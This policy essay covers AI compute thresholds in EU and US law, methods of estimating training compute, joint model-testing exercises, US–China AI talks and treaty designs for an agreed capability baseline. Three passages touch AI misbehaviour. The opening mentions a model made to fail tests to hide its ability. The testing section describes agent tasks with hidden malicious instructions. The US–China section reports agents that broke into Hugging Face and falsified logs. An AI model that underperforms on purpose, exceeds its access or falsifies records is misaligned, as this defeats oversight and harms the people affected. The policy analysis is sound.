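A developer can hide a model's ability by making it fail a test or keeping it away from testers. Training is harder to hide because a large model needs thousands of chips running for months, which the developer has to set aside in advance. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore used training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, to decide which developers must report to the government. These laws apply to companies and don't require states to report to each other, but they are the closest thing to a working numerical reporting threshold for AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published instructions on how to calculate training compute and how much error is allowed.

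### Why lawmakers count operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, give four reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before the model exists. Outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, could check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a threshold mainly affects the developers with the most resources. They think other measures do worse on these points, but add that the link between compute and capability has weakened.

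A compute threshold is a counting rule, like the agreed number of warheads that START I attributed to each type of missile. Two governments with the same training records should calculate nearly the same number of operations, even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is. The rule will still misclassify some models, because some developers may use compute more efficiently than others. START's negotiators could allow for such errors in advance because the number attributed to each missile type stayed fixed, whereas the relation between compute and capability changes every year.

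### The thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. They must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

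A developer can contest the presumption under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. Its published answers on general-purpose models list test results, the number of users and access to tools among the possible grounds. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

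California's threshold is ten times higher. Its 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois thresholds closely follow the other two states'.

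California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York first planned to identify large developers by their spending on compute, more than $5 million on one model and $100 million overall, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state switched to revenue. Revenue is easier to check in a company's accounts, but it would be a poor test for a treaty because a military laboratory may have none.

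A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but falls outside California's definition. The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, while the European one mentions only floating-point operations.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They describe two methods. One works from the design of the model:

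training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. During training, the model makes a prediction for each token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token. Training it on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10 percent below the EU threshold.

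The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model had 10^12 parameters and used a tenth of them for each token, an outsider who knew only the total would estimate 9 × 10^25 operations, ten times the actual number.

The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

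Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak that the chips achieve. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would perform 2.33 × 10^25. The result then depends on the assumed utilisation:

| Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
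|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 42.9% | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold |
| 45% | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes |

Two engineers could reasonably expect the same machines to run at 35 and 45 percent of peak performance, and only the one who expected 45 percent would conclude that the model was reportable. The Commission assumed 50 percent in its worked examples, which concern much smaller models. The developer would need almost 37,000 of these chips to reach the Californian threshold in 90 days at 35 percent.

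An inspector who has both kinds of information can compare them. If the 3,000 chips trained the model with 100 billion parameters, the two formulas give the same total at a utilisation of 38.6 percent, which is plausible. A result of 95 percent would suggest that the developer had used more chips than it declared, and 10 percent could mean that the chips had also been used for other work. Erben and colleagues propose this kind of comparison, along with protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of large computing clusters. A developer could defeat the comparison by giving false figures that are consistent with each other, just as two nuclear plants under one government could report matching false figures for a shipment.

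The choice of method can bias the estimate. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole prediction step adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six, so a count from chip logs would be a third higher than one from the design formula. The Commission says developers need not count this repeated work, which would raise the total for the model above from 9 × 10^24 operations to 1.2 × 10^25. An agreement that said only "operations used in training" would not specify whether to count it, and the parties would discover the difference when they first exchanged data.

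### When the developer must report

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the main training run, since they have to plan for the chips by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

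Suppose the developer with 3,000 chips expects 35 percent utilisation and starts training without notifying anyone. If it achieves 45 percent, the run will pass 10^25 operations on day 86 of 90. But the developer will see the higher speed in its logs within the first weeks, and the two-week notification period begins when it knows that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission should therefore hear long before day 86. A capability test cannot give such early notice because it needs a model to test.

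The duty applies to developers that plan to put a model on the EU market. Another government would worry at least as much about models that nobody intends to sell, so a treaty would need to cover those too.

### What a 30 percent margin allows

The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the number they report. It allows this margin because developers often have to estimate before training is complete. It also asks them to record their assumptions and the associated uncertainty.

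If a developer reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure may lie anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The range around any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 also includes the threshold, so such an estimate can meet the Commission's standard of accuracy and still leave unclear whether the model is above or below it.

The guidelines do not specify how likely the true figure is to fall within the 30 percent margin. If that probability is 95 percent and the errors follow a bell curve, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations has about a 5 percent chance of being over the threshold. If the probability is only 50 percent, the chance is about 29 percent. American officials faced the same ambiguity when they used "a factor of two" to describe the uncertainty in nuclear test yields.

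A developer can also use the margin to justify a low estimate. If its engineers could defend any estimate between 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, it may prefer the lowest, and the true figure could be nearly 1.29 × 10^25 and still fall within the 30 percent margin. The requirement to use its best judgement is meant to prevent this, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that the developer believed another number. The developer has less room to do this as training proceeds, because it then has logs of what its chips did.

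### Central estimate, upper bound or early warning

A reporting rule has to specify which number the developer compares with the threshold. The Commission uses the central estimate, so a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP need not be reported yet. But the Commission also says a notification may be required once the developer can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", which leaves some doubt about when the developer must report. Erben and colleagues had asked for more clarity on how certain a developer has to be.

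Lawmakers could instead require a report as soon as the upper end of the margin reaches the threshold. With a 30 percent margin, that happens at an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24. Or they could add an early-warning level well below the threshold, such as 5 × 10^24, where developers only give notice that they are getting close and take on the full duties later.

The table compares the three rules for two models whose true training compute was 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The comparison assumes that estimates are honest and fall within 30 percent of the true value 95 percent of the time.

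| Rule | Estimate that triggers a report | Chance that the 8 × 10^24 model is reported | Chance that the 1.2 × 10^25 model is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10^25 | 5% | 14% |
| Upper bound | 7.7 × 10^24 | 60% | 1% |
| Early warning | 5 × 10^24 | 99% | less than 0.01% |

Under the central-estimate rule, which compares a developer's central estimate of training compute with the threshold, an estimate that is too high can give the developer duties it does not owe, and one that is too low can cause the government to miss a model. For a model near the threshold, the two risks are about equal if the errors are random. If developers choose assumptions that keep their estimates below the threshold, most of the errors will be models the government misses.

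Under the upper-bound rule, developers with wider margins of error have to report at lower estimates. A developer that narrowed its margin to 10 percent would not have to report until its estimate reached 9.1 × 10^24. This would give it a reason to measure better, but also a reason to claim a narrower margin than it had. The government could discourage false claims by comparing each forecast with the final logs and refusing narrow margins to developers whose past forecasts fell outside their stated margins.

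With an early-warning level, the 99 percent in the table is no longer a false-alarm rate, because a notice does not mean that the model is over the threshold. The drawbacks are more paperwork for developers and officials, and more disclosure of developers' plans. The US–Soviet protocol of 1990 similarly required more checks on nuclear tests with higher planned yields. Between states, the early notices would probably be worth the extra paperwork and disclosure, since a government that misses a foreign model usually has no other way to learn of it in time.

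### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers now do much of their work after the main training run, so a counting rule has to specify which later work counts toward the compute total. The European Commission treats a model and its later versions from the same developer as one model, and in general counts all compute that contributes to its abilities. If the developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, it must count the operations used to generate that data, including those spent on samples it discarded.

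Suppose the developer of the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations used a model of the same size to generate 6 trillion tokens of text and kept the best tenth for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and raises the total to 1.02 × 10^25. If the developer counted only the operations used to generate the text it kept, the total would be 9.12 × 10^24 and the model would stay under the threshold.

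Developers may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any larger "parent" model that the new one learned to imitate, a technique called distillation. Counting the parent's training would make every small model distilled from a large one subject to reporting. But leaving it out means a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could acquire much of the ability of a parent trained with 5 × 10^25 and remain far below the threshold.

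Other companies can also modify a model, especially an open-weight one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^24. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis describes an earlier bill, which never became law, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

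None of these rules covers the compute used to run the finished model. Erben and colleagues point to models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better because they reason at greater length before answering. A user who pays for ten times as much reasoning may get a more capable system, but its training compute stays the same. Two governments could therefore agree exactly on a model's training compute and still disagree about what it can do.

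### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every 6 months.

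The table applies the 2024 estimate and the ends of its interval to an ability that takes 10^25 operations today:

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |

At the fastest rate, training the model would take less than 10^23 FLOP after three years, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed would fall well below the reporting threshold. This decline also soon exceeds the measurement error. With a halving time of 8 months, the compute needed falls by 30 percent in about four months.

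The true rate of algorithmic progress may differ between models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain depends on the scale of training, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. All these figures mostly describe the main training run, so they miss many of the gains from later training and longer reasoning.

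Efficiency differs between developers as well as over time. If one country's best developer needs 2 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain ability and another country's needs 8 × 10^24, a threshold between the two would require only the first country to report. This would favor the country with the better methods, and the other might reject the threshold as unequal treatment.

### Raising the threshold, lowering it or adding tests

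Developers have also been using more compute, so a growing number of models pass 10^25. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to do so within months. Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require the EU to raise its threshold. If the purpose is instead to catch every model that could, say, help an amateur attack a power grid, the EU would have to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. A government cannot do both with one threshold, and two governments that have not agreed on the purpose will disagree at every revision about whether to raise or lower it.

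France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. The threshold was still 10^25 in July. The California Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definition, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

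The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that thresholds based on a single measure move the AI Act away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technical method. The Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks, but LexisNexis reports that work on the criteria for systemic risk is a lower priority. Capability tests would catch an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold, but they raise the same disputes over test choice and elicitation that divide estimates of the US–China gap. Governments could use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide which models face stricter duties.

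Two states would find it harder than the Commission to revise a threshold, because each could block a change that hurt it. They could avoid repeated negotiations by writing a schedule into the agreement that lowers the threshold every year to match gains in efficiency. But they would first have to agree on the rate. After three years, a schedule based on a halving time of 5 months would set the threshold about 25 times lower than one based on 14 months, a far larger difference than the 30 percent error allowed in measuring a model's compute.

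## Joint tests, joint reports and the US–China dialogue

Governments can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but they need tests to find out what those models can do. Nine countries and the European Union have practised testing models together since November 2024 as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. China is not a member. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

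The network has published three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. A search reported in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so the exercises provide more evidence about why results differ than about how capable any model is.

### One model, three scores

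In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. They used a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K and a reading test called SQuAD2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They knew that both tests were probably too easy to distinguish leading models, but easy tests were good enough for comparing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores:

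| Institute | Mathematics (%) | Reading (F1 score) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one. The three teams shared their code and output logs, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to the limit on how much text the model could write and to how the software extracted the final answer. A model gets no credit if it solves a problem but runs out of space before stating the answer, or if the software doesn't recognise its correct answer. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

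Nobody would have detected this error from the margins in the table. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, and on a test that long, 0.6 points is about one standard deviation of random error. Singapore's first score was too low by about ten times that amount.

The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points, although nobody made a mistake. The gap came from elicitation, because the American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. If an agreement had required governments to report any model scoring above 80, the American institute would have reported this one and the other two would not. The network thinks the right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. A government worried about a skilled attacker would want the highest score anyone can get from the model, while one interested in ordinary use might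 prefer the British figure.

The teams proposed two remedies. Institutes could write down their methods before testing, so that nobody chooses them after seeing the results. They could also report how scores vary across several ways of prompting, instead of publishing one number.

Like the US–Soviet nuclear experiment of 1988, the exercise let several parties measure the same object by their own methods. The AI institutes had a much easier time explaining why their results differed, because anyone could download the model and the questions, and the answers were harmless. If the institutes had been testing whether an unreleased model could attack a power grid, the logs might have contained working attacks that they were reluctant to share.

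### Shared tools and shared faults

For the second exercise, the members agreed on the prompts for the cyber tests in advance and used a single software framework, the British institute's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) credits this with faster review and more robust evaluation. The British institute ran all the cyber tests on Mistral Large, a French open-weight model. The tests used 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark, each in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The model attempted each task and prompt ten times, and other members then analysed the logs.

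This prevented the kind of discrepancy that had appeared in the pilot, but such discrepancies can also reveal errors. The teams in the pilot discovered the faulty settings because three of them had measured separately and got different answers. When one institute runs a test and the others study its logs, they can catch errors that show up in the logs, but they have no second score to compare.

The third exercise shows why a second score might not be enough either. It tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Three members ran the cyber tests: the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's part. The three agreed on a common setup, then each changed different settings to see how this affected the scores of two open models (Seah, Zheng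 and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

The choice of benchmark mattered most. One model solved about 68 percent of the tasks in the InterCode benchmark but only about 10 percent of those in Cybench. Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference. Running each task up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but further attempts added little.

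The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, affected the two models differently. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on InterCode fell by about 39 percent. The other model's score hardly changed, perhaps because it had extra settings that limited unlikely words. If two governments agreed to test every model at a temperature of 1.15, they would put one of these models at a disadvantage. A fairer rule might let each developer specify its model's settings, provided that testers could try others.

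Some failures came from problems with the tests rather than the models. One task told the agent to look for a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another task, which required a file from the internet. The testers could open the file in a web browser, so the test environment probably caused the failures. An automated scan of the logs flagged internet failures in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode tasks and in very few easy ones. Some of those tasks may therefore have been hard mainly because the agents could not get online.

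If every institute uses that environment, they will agree on a score that is too low, so close agreement would be poor evidence of accuracy. Institutes can guard against this by agreeing on what to measure but building the test environments separately. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tried this in 2026 when testing how agents leak data.

### When the judges disagree

One advantage of the hacking tasks as a basis for agreement is that success is clear-cut, because the agent either finds the right hidden string of characters or does not. Much of the network's other work concerned *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In those tests, someone has to decide whether each answer is acceptable.

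In the second exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages on requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' rules. A third AI model judged the answers, and people then checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15 percent and Mandarin at 10.6 percent. The disagreements arose most often when a model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

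Agents were harder to judge. In the third exercise, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others contained a hidden malicious instruction. Human reviewers found that one model behaved safely in 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in 23 percent. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

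A score on 156 tasks has a 95 percent margin of random error of about 8 points either way, but the choice of judge can matter more. If, in every 100 tasks, an AI judge passes 25 that people would fail and fails 5 that people would pass, its pass rate will be 20 points too high. Seah and colleagues found that the two AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. A correction worked out in one language could therefore make the results worse in another.

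Human reviewers disagreed too. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the reviewer of the Chinese answers counted it as a successful attack and the reviewer of the English answers did not. Canadian staff translated the Cantonese test for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some of the prompts no longer described anything illegal. Two states with different laws on speech, privacy or copyright would often have such disagreements, which is a reason to build a shared baseline from tasks with checkable results.

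### What the institutes agree on, and who runs the tests

Members of the network met in San Diego in late 2025 and published a list of points they agreed on. They said evaluators should state the purpose of a test before designing it, decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and check the logs for faults. The report should describe the methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, include estimates of uncertainty, and describe each evaluation separately, including how much elicitation went into it.

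These rules would have helped with most of the problems in the three exercises. A report that followed them would have shown that the American reading score came from more elaborate instructions than the British one. But the members did not say how wide an error margin can be or what confidence level it should use, and they set no standard amount of elicitation, so two institutes could follow every rule and still publish scores ten points apart.

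They listed several open questions, some of which would be central to a treaty. They had not settled what evaluators should prioritise when time and money are short, including in elicitation, or how much to share about methods that could help reproduce a dangerous ability. They were also unsure how to test whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, rather than the models alone. UK AISI says Britain, which coordinates the network in 2026, will lead work on more detailed guidance later in the year.

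Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have not promised to accept one another's results. In their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), they committed to building a shared scientific basis for assessing risk and said this might involve joint assessments. The same paragraph leaves each member free to carry out, apply and adapt its own assessments.

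Some members could not easily produce their own results anyway. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once, but there is no record that Canada or Kenya did. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. The records may be incomplete, and Canada may have chosen its role. Still, a government that only translates questions and marks answers depends on someone else's measurement and would have trouble defending a different figure in a negotiation.

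The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though it remains a member of the network. Its institute has kept working with the British one, most notably on the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. That assessment is closer to a shared capability estimate than anything the network has published. However, both governments were examining a third country's model, and neither had to accept an estimate for a model from its own country.

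### Expert reports that governments do not approve

Governments can also ask scientists to assess the evidence. After the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

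About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. When researchers disagree, the writers explain which claims are disputed and how strong the evidence is on each side. No government approves the wording, so none can formally record an objection to a particular sentence.

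The report does not need governments' approval, so it can be produced much faster than those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which do. A government can also support the project without accepting anything in the report. China and the UK were among the backers of the 2026 edition, while the United States declined to back it. A Chinese negotiator could cite the report's description of what AI models can do, but neither China nor the United States would be bound by it.

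In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general proposes 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they can agree or disagree with one another without committing a government. They write an annual summary that is supposed to inform policy without recommending any.

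The Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote gave the panel wide political support, but the United States, which has the most capable models, had rejected it before it wrote anything. The vote also covered only the panel's membership, not its findings.

Both bodies could help negotiators agree on definitions and on which evidence deserves attention. They would be less useful for setting a figure such as a 60 percent success rate on hacking tasks. They review published research and do not run their own tests, so they have the same difficulty assessing unreleased models as everyone else outside the companies.

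### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are not both in the testing network, so any joint figure for their models would have to come from talks between them. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who confirmed that they had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a narrower aim, a "protocol" that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

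Officials took up the subject again in September, just before the next summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges, held during consultations on economic and trade issues, as candid and constructive. Late that month, after the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

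The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different tests. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese company's server and left without damaging anything would require a warning under Triolo's test but not under Chan's.

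Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A government can pass on a warning only if it knows what has happened, and finding out may take time. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

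Bessent went somewhat further in a November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Later that month he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

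Other statements that month were less encouraging. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had nothing to announce. Xi called for coordination on AI, while Trump rejected global AI regulation. These positions make the dialogue less likely to produce binding limits soon, though they do not rule out an exchange between the two governments.

Neither government has announced an exchange of capability estimates. They have not agreed on common tests or on a capability threshold that would require one to notify the other. Bessent spoke of exchanging practices. That could mean only that each side describes how its laboratories test models, or it could mean sharing the prompts, time limits and scoring rules behind particular results. The 2024 pilot exercise suggests that only the second kind of exchange would explain why two institutes got different scores, and in that exercise the teams also needed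 each other's code and logs.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate. He expects the dialogue mainly to help each government understand the risks and to build confidence. Triolo thinks the incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they send through it. The G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 gives the two governments another chance to add to what they have agreed.

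## Turning national estimates into one AI baseline

The United States and China have not exchanged capability estimates, but researchers have drafted several agreements that the two countries might one day sign. Most of these designs start from computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and gives an example of how a violator could evade each. It also suggests that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Inspectors can find and count chips more reliably than they can measure what a model can do.

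### What the published designs would declare

Baker and colleagues would have companies declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for, including the resulting models, training data and code. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. The other side then checks that the declared work happened as described, that the models comply with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. A rule could require regular capability tests, but Baker and colleagues leave negotiators to decide what to test and what result is too high.

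*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats testing a rival's model as a goal in itself. One reason to test is to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. The tester has to know it was given the right model, and neither side should be able to steal the other's secrets during the test. The test also has to measure what matters, but according to the study, the science of evaluation may be too immature for that even if engineers solve the other two problems.

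The fullest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and update it at least every 90 days. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations required. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site.

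Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A technical body would then evaluate models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds should change. The body would need to know how capable models trained with 10^22 operations were at the start to tell whether such models were becoming more dangerous. A capability baseline is therefore useful even in an agreement based on compute.

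The treaty text comes with a hypothetical sequence of steps towards the treaty, and one of these steps is closer to a baseline. Every year, the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures about the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems. Each government would describe only its own systems. Scher and colleagues use the term "baseline confidence" for what intelligence agencies know about the location and size of computing clusters. None of these designs is known to provide for an agreed starting figure for capability.

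A ban at 10^24 operations makes such a figure less urgent, because it would stop both countries well below the level of their best models. But between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and people could keep using them after the treaty took effect, so each side would still want to know how good the other's were. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. Neither government could judge how serious that loss would be without an estimate of the lead.

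### Six steps to an agreed figure

Two governments could build a capability baseline in six steps. No known published design contains all six. The table shows what exists for AI and what would have to be adapted from arms control.

| Step | Source for AI | Arms-control precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Agree definitions | Partly, in the testing network's shared methods | CFE Treaty |
| Calibrate both sides' tests on open-weight models | Partly, in the network's joint tests | Joint nuclear experiment of 1988 |
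| Declare one's own systems | Baker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues | SALT II to New START |
| Compare with private estimates | Scher and colleagues, for compliance in general | SALT II to New START |
| Record the difference | None known | Shipper–receiver differences |
| Set a date for revision | Scher and colleagues, for chips and thresholds | New START's twice-yearly data |

**Definitions.** The parties would have to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and computing budget, how to score a model that cheats, and whether unreleased models count. It is best to agree before either side shows any results. Scher and colleagues' rule for counting operations is an example of how specific a definition needs to be. Chips can calculate in several number formats, so the rule counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is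 higher. A developer therefore can't lower its total by changing formats.

**Calibration.** Both governments would then run the agreed tests on the same open-weight models and exchange their scores and logs. Suppose one government's laboratory scores three models at 40, 52 and 61 percent, and the other's scores them at 34, 46 and 55. If both ran the same tasks many times, chance explains little of this steady six-point gap, so the laboratories must differ in how they run the test. The governments could look for the cause in the logs and, if they don't find it, correct for the six points.

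The correction might not hold for closed models. If the second laboratory scores lower because it allows less time, the gap between the two laboratories' scores could be much larger for a stronger model that can work on long tasks. American analysts made a similar mistake when they applied a formula based on explosions in Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan. The parties could reduce the risk by calibrating on the strongest open-weight models they can find. In 2026 those were Chinese, so both governments would understand Chinese models better than American ones.

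**Declaration.** Each government would state a score for every model above an agreed level, preferably including unreleased models. With each score, it would give an error margin, the probability that the true score falls within that margin, and how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities.

Each government would check the other's declarations against its own estimates. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using their intelligence agencies and everything the technical body collects. As in the missile treaties, neither would have to publish its estimates.

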